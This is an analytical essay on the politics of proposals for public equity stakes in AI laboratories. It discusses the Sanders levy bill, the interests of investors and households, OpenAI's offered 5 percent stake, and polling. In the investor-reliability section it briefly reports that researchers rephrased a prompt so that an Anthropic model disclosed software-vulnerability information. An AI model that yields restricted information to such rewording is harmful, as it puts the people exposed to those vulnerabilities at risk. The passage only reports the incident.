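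The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI version would face the same dispute over timing, because the country in the lead would want proof of its rival's compliance before handing over its laboratories. American companies could resist such a body by insisting that China go first, without opposing the principle.

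## Investors as political allies

AI companies need allies to repeat their arguments about China and state power, and their investors have a direct reason to do so. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes Senator Sanders telling the Senate on June 1, 2026 that instead of profits he would tax "something that is far more valuable than that: the stock". The tax would fall on shareholders, who range from Amazon to a nurse with a retirement account. They differ in how much they would lose and what they could do about it.

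### What each kind of investor would lose

Cloud and chip companies have some of the largest holdings. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. A compulsory half share would have cost Amazon about $80 billion and Google about $73 billion, not counting what the bill would take from their own AI businesses. Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and other suppliers also bought stock at the offer price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts their purchases at $26 billion, including $10 billion each from Nvidia and Google.

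These companies also sell to Anthropic, and a takeover might leave that business intact. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. A government that took over Anthropic and honoured those contracts would be a safer customer than a young company that has to keep raising money. Cloud and chip companies therefore have a strong reason to oppose the Sanders bill, which would tax them too, but a weaker reason to oppose a takeover of the AI laboratories alone. They already have large lobbying operations in Washington that they could use against either.

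Venture capital firms invest in many young companies, expect most of them to fail, and depend on a few very large successes. The Sanders bill would tax those successes. A new company would owe half its stock once it reached $200 million in annual AI receipts, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies, nine fail, and the tenth stake grows to $300 million. The fund has tripled its $100 million, but under the bill it would end up with $150 million. Venture investors can fund political campaigns with their own money, as Andreessen and Horowitz do, but they usually sell their stake in a company after it goes public and then have less reason to defend it.

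Foreign governments own stakes in AI companies through their investment funds. Qatar's fund joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. US law bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money in American elections, so these funds have to hire lobbyists or ask their governments to raise the matter with Washington. Singapore's GIC, another Anthropic investor, might be able to take an expropriation claim to arbitration under Singapore's trade agreement with the United States. Open pressure from abroad could easily backfire, though, because supporters of public ownership would ask why Qatar may own part of Anthropic when the American public may not.

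Lenders have the least to fear, because shareholders absorb losses first and the Sanders bill would leave a company's debts in place. Their main worry would be that a company could no longer sell new stock and would default as a result. Lenders often insist on a clause that lets them demand repayment if control of the borrower changes, and a company could cite this possible repayment as one of the costs of a takeover.

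Some lenders are also shareholders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Amazon still holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. If Amazon converted them all, the new shares would be worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price. Judging by the conversion prices, Amazon lent only $3 billion to $8 billion, so its claim as a creditor would cover only a small part of what it could lose.

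Ordinary shareholders would each lose far less, but together they have many more votes. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58 percent of American families owned stock, many of them only through funds and retirement accounts, and that the typical stock-owning family held about $52,000. Few of them follow AI legislation closely. They would matter politically only if someone told them what they stood to lose and the amount was large enough to change their votes.

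### How share ownership can change votes

*Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) analyzes how and when a government that sells a state company can use the sale to stop a later government from undoing it.

The model has two parties. The party in power favours markets, and the opposition favours redistribution from rich to poor. Middle-class voters decide the election, and at the start they would gain from redistribution. Everyone votes for whatever pays them more, and neither party can make a binding promise about what it will do after the election.

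Before the election, the government sells shares in the company for less than they are worth. It can't reserve them for the middle class, because the law generally forbids that in a large sale. But the low price attracts more buyers than there are shares, so the government has to ration them, and it can favor people who want only a few. By election day, a middle-class voter owns some stock. She compares what redistribution would give her with how much it would reduce the value of her shares. If she owns enough, she votes for the party she would otherwise have voted out, and the shares keep their value because voters like her keep that party in power.

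Suppose redistribution would pay a voter $500 and halve the value of her shares. If she owns $600 of stock, she would lose $300 on it and still come out ahead, so she favours redistribution. If she owns $1,200, she would lose $600 and votes against it. For her to oppose redistribution, the government has to get her to own more than $1,000 of stock.

The plan can fail if investors expect it to. Biais and Perotti point out in *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an earlier version of the article, that an investor who thinks others won't buy will also expect the opposition to win and the shares to lose value, so she won't buy either. If enough investors reason this way, their fear comes true. Giving the shares away avoids this problem. Inequality makes the plan more expensive, because a poorer middle class gains more from redistribution and needs a bigger discount. In an extremely unequal society,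 no discount is enough.

Britain's Conservative government tried something similar in the 1980s. According to Gratton-Lavoie, it encouraged the public to buy and keep shares in state companies with incentives including low share prices, special discounts, payment by instalments and loyalty bonuses. The Labour Party eventually dropped its plans to take back the telephone and gas companies, although share ownership was only one of the reasons. But Labour won the 1997 election by a landslide after promising a one-off tax on the privatized utilities, and the tax raised about £5 billion. Wide share ownership may therefore protect a company better against a takeover than against a single large tax, and Sanders's proposed half share is written as a tax.

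### Anthropic's listing and a possible OpenAI listing

Anthropic's listing was far too small to have the effect that Biais and Perotti describe. The company sold $81.3 billion of stock to the public. Split equally among American households, that would be about $600 each. A law that halved the stock's value would then cost each household about $300 once, less than a third of Sanders's estimate of one person's payment for one year. The actual buyers were mostly institutions and richer people.

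Anthropic also had no reason to sell its shares cheaply. A government in the model gives up revenue to win votes, but a company selling stock wants the money. On the second day of trading, the shares closed at $88.91, only 7 percent above the offer price.

Ownership of Anthropic will spread as early investors sell their shares and as index funds, which buy every company in a given stock index, add the company. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected Anthropic to benefit from new rules on adding newly listed companies to indexes. Savers who acquire AI stock through index funds don't choose it and may not know they have it, unlike the voters in the model, who know exactly what they own.

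OpenAI could follow the model more closely by offering cheap shares to small investors or to people who use ChatGPT. Lawyers were working on its listing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). But an average household of about 2.5 people would expect $2,500 a year under the Sanders bill, and it would need over $5,000 of affected stock to lose more than that. Giving every household that much would take about $670 billion of shares.

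The same mechanism would work for Sanders once payments began, because voters would then lose money if the law were repealed. Alaska's state fund, which invests oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. When Governor Bill Walker cut the payment in 2016, he lost much of his support. AI companies therefore have good reason to stop the bill before payments begin.

### A household under the Sanders bill

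Suppose a couple has $60,000 in a stock fund, with 5 percent of it, or $3,000, in businesses the bill covers. The bill would halve the value of that $3,000, a one-time loss of about $1,500. Sanders estimates that each person would receive more than $1,000 a year, so the couple would be about $500 ahead after the first year.

This assumes the bill would not reduce the total value of the companies or anything else in the fund. If investors expected public directors to hold back profitable products, the loss would be larger.

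The 5 percent may also be too low, even though a company with other businesses would give up a stake only in its AI business, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders values the public's half at $7 trillion, which makes the affected businesses worth $14 trillion. That is about a fifth of the American stock market, assuming the market is worth roughly $70 trillion, although some of these businesses aren't listed. If a fifth of the household's fund were in them, the couple would lose $6,000 and need three years of payments to recover it.

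It is even more doubtful that the companies could pay. Under the bill, the money would have to come from dividends, and a section of Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is titled "There Will Be No Dividends". He reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. For the fund to receive 5 percent a year on half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders a total of $75 billion a year, almost ten times the rate at which it was generating cash. Nvidia and Google earn far more, so the fund as a whole might do better.

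The table shows how much stock one person would have to own for the loss to equal the gain. A couple would have to own twice as much. The table counts $1,000 a year forever as worth $20,000 today, because $20,000 would earn $1,000 a year at 5 percent interest.

| What the person expects to receive | Value today | Stock needed if 5% is affected | Stock needed if 20% is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
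| $1,000 a year for ever | $20,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $100 a year for ever | $2,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| One payment of $1,000 | $1,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | any amount | any amount |

Voters who considered only money and believed Sanders's estimate would oppose his bill only if they owned a large fortune in stock, while those who expected a single payment might oppose it if they owned $10,000 in stock. The companies would therefore gain more by persuading voters that the payments will never arrive than by getting them to buy shares. Few people own enough stock to oppose the bill regardless of the payments they expect, but those who do are influential. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of all stock held by households, and they vote and donate more than other households.

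### Why a government might avoid frightening investors

Even a bill that would leave most households better off could alarm officials, because share prices would fall long before households received their first payment. This is a form of the structural power that Lindblom described, except that officials would be reacting to falling markets instead of lost jobs.

The loss would spread well beyond the AI labs. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If investors stopped funding the company and it couldn't keep those commitments, its suppliers, some of which have borrowed to build the data centers, would lose revenue they had planned on. Changes in Anthropic's value also affect other companies' reported profits. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion from its holdings in private companies, and Lichtenberg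 attributes most of that to Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake in Anthropic.

Amazon and Alphabet are in almost every broad American stock fund. By late 2025, the ten largest companies made up about 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and most of them were investing heavily in AI or selling to companies that were. A fall in AI stocks would therefore hurt many savers who never chose to invest in AI.

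Pension funds would bring in allies who might otherwise agree with Sanders. State pension funds promise fixed benefits to teachers, police officers and other public employees, so governments usually have to contribute more when the funds' investments fall short. Suppose a fund keeps 40 percent of its money in American stocks, with a fifth of that in affected businesses. Halving the value of those shares would cost the fund 4 percent of its assets, or $20 billion for a fund of $500 billion, a little smaller than California's largest. A Democratic governor who had to find the money might well ask the state's senators to vote no.

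This protection depends on the companies doing well. If AI stocks had already collapsed, a takeover could look like the way to limit the damage. In September 2008 the US government took a stake of nearly 80 percent in the insurer AIG because officials feared its failure would harm the banks that had done business with it.

### What Anthropic told investors about the government

Companies that sell stock to the public have to describe the risks in a prospectus. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic wrote that officials might open investigations, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than others in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The filing also covers its court case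 against the Pentagon, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls on its models. Anthropic added that it had supported political groups and expected to continue.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the filing's political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the filing may leave out the risk of the government seizing control cheaply by taking only the shares that carry it. Both could be right, because a general warning about nationalization need not mention that method.

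That method would divide the founders from the investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects most of the board, and one share owned by the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share gives any claim on profit. Amazon, Google and the other business partners mostly hold stock with no vote. Outside investors therefore have almost no control to lose, and if a takeover left their stock in place, they might care mainly about who would run the company better.

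The warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects any of this to happen. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn of policy changes, and lawyers include even unlikely risks so that shareholders can't later sue over an omission. But the warnings could weaken investors' position in a later dispute. When a rule reduces the value of property without taking it outright, American courts consider what the owner could reasonably have expected, and these investors bought after Anthropic had warned them of the risk.

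### How reliable investors would be

Anthropic's experience with Amazon suggests some caution about relying on investors as allies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, recounts media reports that Amazon's researchers had rephrased a question to get one of the models, Fable 5, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and that Amazon had reported this to the White House. According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could produce the same information.

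Amazon may have been sincerely worried, but it also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that a setback for the leading laboratory didn't hurt Amazon much. Either way, if the reports are accurate, one of Anthropic's largest investors gave the government its reason to intervene. Anthropic acknowledges that its investors can have conflicting interests in its prospectus, where it describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at the same time.

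Share prices offer little evidence of what investors thought about public ownership in June and July 2026, when Sanders published his bill and Trump endorsed government stakes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet. Even for a listed company that worked only on AI, a 1 percent chance of losing half its value would justify a fall of only 0.5 percent, no more than an ordinary day's movement. Anthropic's valuation rose from nearly $1 trillion in mid-June to $1.5 trillion at its listing. Its business grew quickly in between, so the rise doesn't prove that investors ignored the government, but the June order didn't deter them from investing.

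The evidence on minority stakes is better, and it suggests that investors often like them. Intel's shares rose about 7 percent on August 14, 2025, after reports that the government might take a stake, and another 5.5 percent on August 22, when the two sides announced the deal. The second rise is harder to interpret because the whole market rose that day on hopes of lower interest rates. Still, the government was buying its shares at $20.47 when the market price was $24.80, and that discount alone should have pushed the price down. Shares in Lithium Americas nearly doubled in a day that September on news of a possible government stake.

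Investors may have seen the government's stakes in companies such as Intel and Lithium Americas as an implied guarantee that it would not let them fail. They also had reason to welcome the deals because Intel's secured grant money that the administration might otherwise have withheld, and Lithium Americas needed a federal loan. But Intel warned shareholders that the stake could hurt its sales abroad. None of these companies faced anything like the transfer of half its stock without payment, so the rises in their share prices are evidence only about small stakes that come with public money.

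An implied guarantee can also end badly for shareholders. Investors long assumed that the government would back Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned mortgage companies that Congress had created, so the companies could borrow cheaply. The government did rescue them in September 2008, but it took control of both and the right to almost 80 percent of their common stock, and the existing shares lost most of their value.

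## Offering the government a minority stake

An AI company could offer the government a small stake in the hope of avoiding the loss of half its stock later. Investors often welcome small government stakes, so the offer would carry little risk of a shareholder revolt. AT&T made a similar pre-emptive concession in 1913, when it accepted limits on buying rival telephone companies.

A company that makes a concession chooses how much to give and usually keeps control, whereas in a nationalization the state sets the terms. A concession can look identical to philanthropy from the outside, but a philanthropist would give the same shares even if nobody were threatening the company. A gift to an official who is holding up the company's export licence may be voluntary on paper, but it is closer to soft nationalization.

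### From a policy paper to a 5 percent offer

Sam Altman first suggested government shares in AI companies to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs* reports that he already had in mind several companies donating stock to start a common fund.

OpenAI published a version of the idea on April 6, 2026, in a 13-page paper titled *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper left open who would provide the fund's first assets and described its proposals as "early and exploratory". Goldman (2026) reported that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and a review in Tech Policy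 Press called the paper a "policymercial".

Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes an earlier and more specific suggestion from Altman that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. If they paid in new stock and the fund never sold any, it would own more than 5 percent of each company after three years and more than half after 28. Altman's plan would therefore reach Senator Sanders's figure, but much more slowly.

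Sanders announced his plan for a compulsory half share at the start of June. On June 3 he met Altman on Capitol Hill, where they discussed AI oversight and the technology industry's money in elections. Altman also met the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, during the visit. Two days later Trump told reporters that the public might become a partner in the companies and that people would "like it better" if they benefited from AI. He also said he had spoken to all the companies, Fortune (2026) reported. His remarks surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

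Trump had small, voluntary stakes in mind. People in the industry had talked about 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump's officials hadn't agreed on where the shares would go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, although the administration had dropped an earlier plan for one over worries about the national debt.

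On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake in itself, worth about $42.6 billion at its most recent valuation of $852 billion. The shares would go into a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's, and other leading AI companies would give similar stakes. A person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

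No other company publicly took up the idea. An unnamed source told Reuters the same day that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic declined to comment. It had recently endorsed investment accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, but that is much less than giving the government its own stock. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, had said in June that the company had not "spent a ton of time on" the idea, according to *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). Google did not answer The Financial Express's questions about government stakes, and xAI declined to comment to the Washington Examiner. One AI lobbyist told Mueller that even the companies that praised the idea would probably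 not make a real effort to carry it out.

Trump was still interested in the autumn. On September 28 he told TIME that he would not nationalize the leading laboratories. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a deal since.

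### The government's other holdings

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimated in June 2026 that the administration held ownership stakes in roughly 20 private companies, as Lichtenberg reports. NOTUS counted at least ten direct investments. Cato's number is higher partly because it includes golden shares and warrants, which are rights to buy stock later at a fixed price. The companies include chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms.

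Most of these companies received something in return. Intel got its grant money, and MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, sold the Defense Department $400 million of preferred stock in July 2025 and obtained a guaranteed minimum price for its main products. OpenAI would be giving its shares away, at least on paper, and it is in a much stronger position than Intel was. The government would also find it hard to buy a stake, because five percent of OpenAI was worth almost five times what the government put into Intel for a share about twice as large.

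Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. In July, when Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, the paper profit was roughly $45 billion. For his figure to be right, the shares would have had to rise by more than another quarter by late September. Even a $45 billion profit helps explain his enthusiasm. But Intel was a struggling company whose shares were cheap, and a fund that acquired OpenAI stock at a valuation of $852 billion would have less room for a similar gain.

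The legal route is also less clear than it was for Intel. The administration acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, while Axios reports that a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need an act of Congress. The Treasury can already accept gifts of stock to reduce the national debt, but it must sell them. Keeping the shares and paying the proceeds to households would require new legislation.

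That makes the concession riskier for the companies. Any member of Congress who wants 20 percent could try to amend a bill that accepts 5 percent. The bill might also fail, because some Republicans doubt the idea. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana raised concerns about it at a hearing and has said he distrusts the companies' leaders.

### When 5 percent is worth giving

Suppose a company's owners care only about money, and their only risk is a levy of half their stock. Let *p* be the probability of the levy if they give the government nothing, and *q* the probability if they give it 5 percent of the stock. Without the gift, they expect to lose 0.5*p* of the company. With it, they lose 0.05 for certain and expect to lose another 0.5*q*. The gift leaves the owners better off only if 0.5(*p* − *q*) is greater than 0.05, which means it has to lower the levy's probability by more than 10 percentage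 points.

The table applies this to a company worth $852 billion, with invented probabilities.

| Chance of levy without the gift | Chance of levy with the gift | Expected loss without the gift | Expected loss with the gift | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $21.3 billion | $42.6 billion | No |
| 15% | 10% | $63.9 billion | $85.2 billion | No |
| 20% | 5% | $85.2 billion | $63.9 billion | Yes |
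| 40% | 25% | $170.4 billion | $149.1 billion | Yes |
| 10% | 15% | $42.6 billion | $106.5 billion | No |

The first row matters most at present. If the levy has less than a 10 percent chance of becoming law, giving away 5 percent of the company costs more than it can be expected to save, even if the gift removes the danger completely. The Sanders bill's chances are probably below that level until at least January 2029, because it would need the signature of a president who says he won't nationalize the laboratories. A company could wait to make its offer until the danger grew, but an offer made the week before a vote would look forced, and legislators who already had the votes to take half would have little reason to accept 5 percent.

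This calculation treats the gift as an extra loss on top of the levy. If the government's 5 percent counted towards its half, the owners would lose 50 percent in total instead of 55, and the required reduction would be a little smaller. For example, it would be 8 percentage points if the chance of the levy after the gift were 20 percent.

A smaller stake doesn't have to lower the chance of the levy as much to be worth giving. Giving 1 percent is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 2 percentage points, which may be why some in the industry talked about stakes of that size. But voters might not notice 1 percent.

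The calculation also helps explain why OpenAI wanted other companies to join. Suppose four equally valuable companies face a 20 percent chance of the levy, and each gift of 5 percent lowers that chance by 4 points for all of them. If one company gives alone, it pays 5 percent of its value for protection worth 2 percent, and its three rivals get the same protection free. If all four give, each pays 5 percent for protection worth 8 percent. All four would be better off than if none gave, but each would do best if only the other three gave. A law requiring every company to give 5 percent would prevent this free riding, but it would also be a smaller version of the bill they want to avoid.

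### What the sum leaves out

A stake could also earn the company favours unrelated to the Sanders bill. When the 5 percent offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. A friendlier government might allow earlier releases, approve power connections for data centers sooner, award more contracts, or bail the company out if it ran short of money. If the gift lowered the chance of the levy by only 3 percentage points, that would be worth about $13 billion to OpenAI's owners. To break even, they would need about $30 billion more from the other benefits, minus any new costs. Faster permits probably wouldn't be worth that much, but selling a new model months earlier might be.

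The drawbacks are just as hard to estimate. Once the government holds shares, officials may ask for a say in whom the company hires or what its models tell people about the president. The company also can't choose who will control the shares later. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that David Sacks opposes government stakes partly because of what they could mean with Democrats in power. Competitors would also complain. A strategist at io.net, which sells computing power over a decentralized network, told Axios that the stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval".

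Refusing could also become expensive. Mueller suggests that if Trump chose to pressure the companies, the export controls he had just imposed on Anthropic could become a step towards public equity. The companies would then have to choose between giving the government a 5 percent stake and losing sales, and the chance of a future levy would hardly affect their decision.

### Whether a stake would satisfy the public

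The argument that a small stake would protect the companies has three premises:

1. People who support public ownership mainly want a share of the money.
2. A small stake would give them enough money to notice.
3. Once they had it, legislators would see less to gain from demanding more.

The first premise is true of some voters but not of the leading advocates. Sanders wants public directors on the boards. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed the talks as an offer of "tip money" and wants American citizens to get half of the equity. NOTUS also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may not feel much better if they own a tiny part of the company responsible.

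The second premise is even weaker. OpenAI's 5 percent stake comes to about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $6. If every business covered by the Sanders bill gave a 5 percent stake, the yearly payment would rise to about $100, based on his office's valuation. Even that payment would depend on dividends, which the AI laboratories are unlikely to pay soon.

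The third premise is plausible if the first two hold, for the same reason that a modest law can forestall a harsher one.

The opposite prediction is that a stake would make further steps toward nationalization easier. On this view, a company that gives up shares because AI draws on everyone's knowledge has accepted the main argument for public ownership and can dispute only the percentage. The new fund would already have staff, accounts and a way to make payments, so a later Congress could increase the government's share without designing a new system. The people receiving payments would also want larger ones.

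The first of these steps is the most convincing. OpenAI could still argue that a gift creates no obligation, but Sanders already quotes the company's wealth fund proposal in support of his own. The second step is true of any new agency. The third depends on who holds the shares, so the disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick matters to the companies. If a government fund holds the stock, a levy enlarges the fund and its beneficiaries gain. If households hold shares in their own accounts, they have some reason to oppose a levy, like the voters in Biais and Perotti's model. At $125 a person, the loss would be about $62, far too little to outweigh the yearly payment Sanders promises, but Bessent's plan would at least move voters toward the companies' side.

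The existing stakes don't show which prediction is right. The government has not demanded a larger share of Intel, which supports the companies' hopes. But it later took stakes in other companies, and Trump said after the Intel deal that he hoped for "many more cases like it". Giving the government a small stake may protect one company while making others more likely targets.

### A shareholder that also regulates

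NOTUS reports that Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, shares Schneier and Nathan Sanders's worry that a government with shares in AI companies would regulate them too gently. If officials expected that blocking a model would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, they would also expect a 5 percent government stake to lose about $4.3 billion.

That is a small sum for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, and tax revenue has not stopped it from restricting the sale of cigarettes, which it has long taxed heavily. But a share price is more visible than future tax revenue, and a president who boasts about the government's Intel profits would probably not want to announce a loss on OpenAI.

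This conflict of interest is part of the deal's appeal to the companies. It would matter little under Trump, who opposes AI regulation anyway, but it could matter much more under a later president who wanted to regulate AI and would lose the government money by doing so.

### The dispute over motives

OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share the gains from AI. The Financial Times, quoted in Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack*, said its purpose was to "clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". The Next Web reads it as a hedge against Sanders's 50 percent proposal. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations,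 raises the possibility that Altman wanted government contracts.

Altman's statements suggest that he is less opposed to a public role than most executives. Around the beginning of March 2026, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, he wrote on X that he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think nationalization was likely on the current course. In the week of the 5 percent report, he wrote that laboratories develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". A passive stake would not give them the power to make those rules.

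Altman took the idea to Trump more than a year before the Sanders bill existed, so it can't have begun as a response to the bill. The size and timing of the 2026 offer are easier to explain politically. A single gift of 5 percent is much less than his old plan would have collected over a decade, and the offer became public while OpenAI needed the White House's approval to release its best models. He may have wanted both to share the wealth and to get those models released. Repeating the offer when OpenAI needed nothing from the government would be better evidence that he wanted to share the wealth.

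## Public hostility and divisions within the industry

Most Americans were already wary of AI when OpenAI offered its 5 percent stake and the industry lobbied and spent on elections. Their wariness limits what the companies can achieve with money and favours. Disputes between the companies also limit their influence, because a legislator who hears two laboratories contradict each other can pick the one she prefers.

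### Backlash and earlier hostility

Backlash is opposition that a campaign itself causes, as when a voter who had no view of AI companies turns against them after learning that they are paying for attacks on her candidate. It does not include the hostility of a voter who already feared for her job, even if she also complains about the advertisements. Companies could end a backlash by stopping the campaign, but the older hostility would remain.

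Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center boom and AI systems that nobody had asked for. The article calls this hostility a backlash.

Comparing districts would help to separate backlash against the advertisements from hostility that would have grown anyway. Suppose hostility to AI companies rose from 60 to 68 percent in districts where super PACs advertised, and from 60 to 66 percent in similar districts where they didn't. Hostility would probably have risen six points without the advertisements, and backlash would account for the other two. A pollster could also reveal who paid for an advertisement to a random half of a sample, then compare that half's opinions with the rest.

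The available evidence is cruder. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of the same survey, with about 1,300 people in each. The share who said there was too little regulation of AI was 65 percent in February and March and 68 percent in June and July, around and after the expensive Bores primary. Chance alone could explain that difference. The first wave came half a year after Leading the Future was founded, so it can't rule out an earlier backlash, but most of the hostility seems to have existed before the heaviest spending. The super PACs' advertisements also rarely mentioned AI, so most viewers had little to react to. The Bores race is the most likely exception, because the news covered the spending itself as a story about AI.

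### When public attention weakens business

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under governments of the left and the right, because voters and most newspapers paid no attention. Legislators relied on the managers' expertise and often left the drafting to working groups that managers dominated. These advantages helped managers much less on executive pay, because it angered voters and politicians could therefore gain by defying business.

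Culpepper's finding suggests that AI companies will do badly on questions the public is watching and better on details that get less attention. A vote on taking half of their stock would be in the news for weeks. The bill's definition of "AI services", which determines who pays, probably wouldn't get that coverage, and neither would the terms of a defence contract. The companies may therefore be better at resisting soft nationalization, which happens largely through such terms, than an open demand for shares.

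Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) found that when business was united, whether it won depended on whether voters leaned its way. Smith identified the issues on which companies agreed from the positions the US Chamber of Commerce took between 1953 and 1996, since an organization with members in every industry avoids taking sides when they disagree. The issues that unite business tend to be ideological and highly visible, so legislators pay close attention to public opinion and election results. By contrast, an industry seeking a narrow favour often has rivals within business but few voters watching.

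Forcing AI companies to give up half their shares would probably unite business, because companies outside AI would fear that they might be next. Smith's evidence implies that even a united business community would lose if voters wanted the shares. But his data predate super PACs, and Congress has enough veto points for a determined minority to stop a popular bill. Nationalization by law therefore probably requires public support, but that support may not be enough.

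### Polls on public ownership

Two pollsters asked Americans about public ownership within a week of each other in June 2026 and got nearly opposite answers. The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 19 percent in favour and 51 percent against. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found 69 percent in favour, and 64 percent when the question named Senator Sanders.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | For | Against | Not sure |
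|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | June 13–15, 1,549 adult citizens | "Should the U.S. government own part of AI companies?" | 19% | 51% | 30% |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 849 adults | Support or oppose a bill by "a Senator" making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" | 69% | 32% | Not offered |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 841 adults | The same, but naming Senator Bernie Sanders | 64% | 36% | Not offered |

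Verasight didn't let people say they were unsure, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone unsure in the YouGov poll had said yes, support would have reached only 49 percent, 20 points below Verasight's higher figure. Most of the rest probably comes from the wording, though the samples could also differ. YouGov asked about ownership by "the U.S. government", while Verasight asked about a fund owned by "the American public". The Sanders bill would create a fund inside the Treasury Department for the public's benefit, so each question describes part of it. In a campaign, opponents would say "government" and supporters would say "public", and the side whose word caught on would have a large advantage.

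Support in the Verasight poll was also shallow. Only 21 percent strongly supported the unnamed senator's bill, while 48 percent somewhat supported it. Opponents with a large advertising budget could try to persuade the second group to change their minds. Support was highest, at 81 percent, among adults under 30, who vote at lower rates than older Americans.

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans supported the transfer when Sanders was not named. When he was named, Republican support fell to 48 percent. The five-point fall in the whole sample is about as large as chance could produce, but the 11-point fall among Republicans is more likely to be real.

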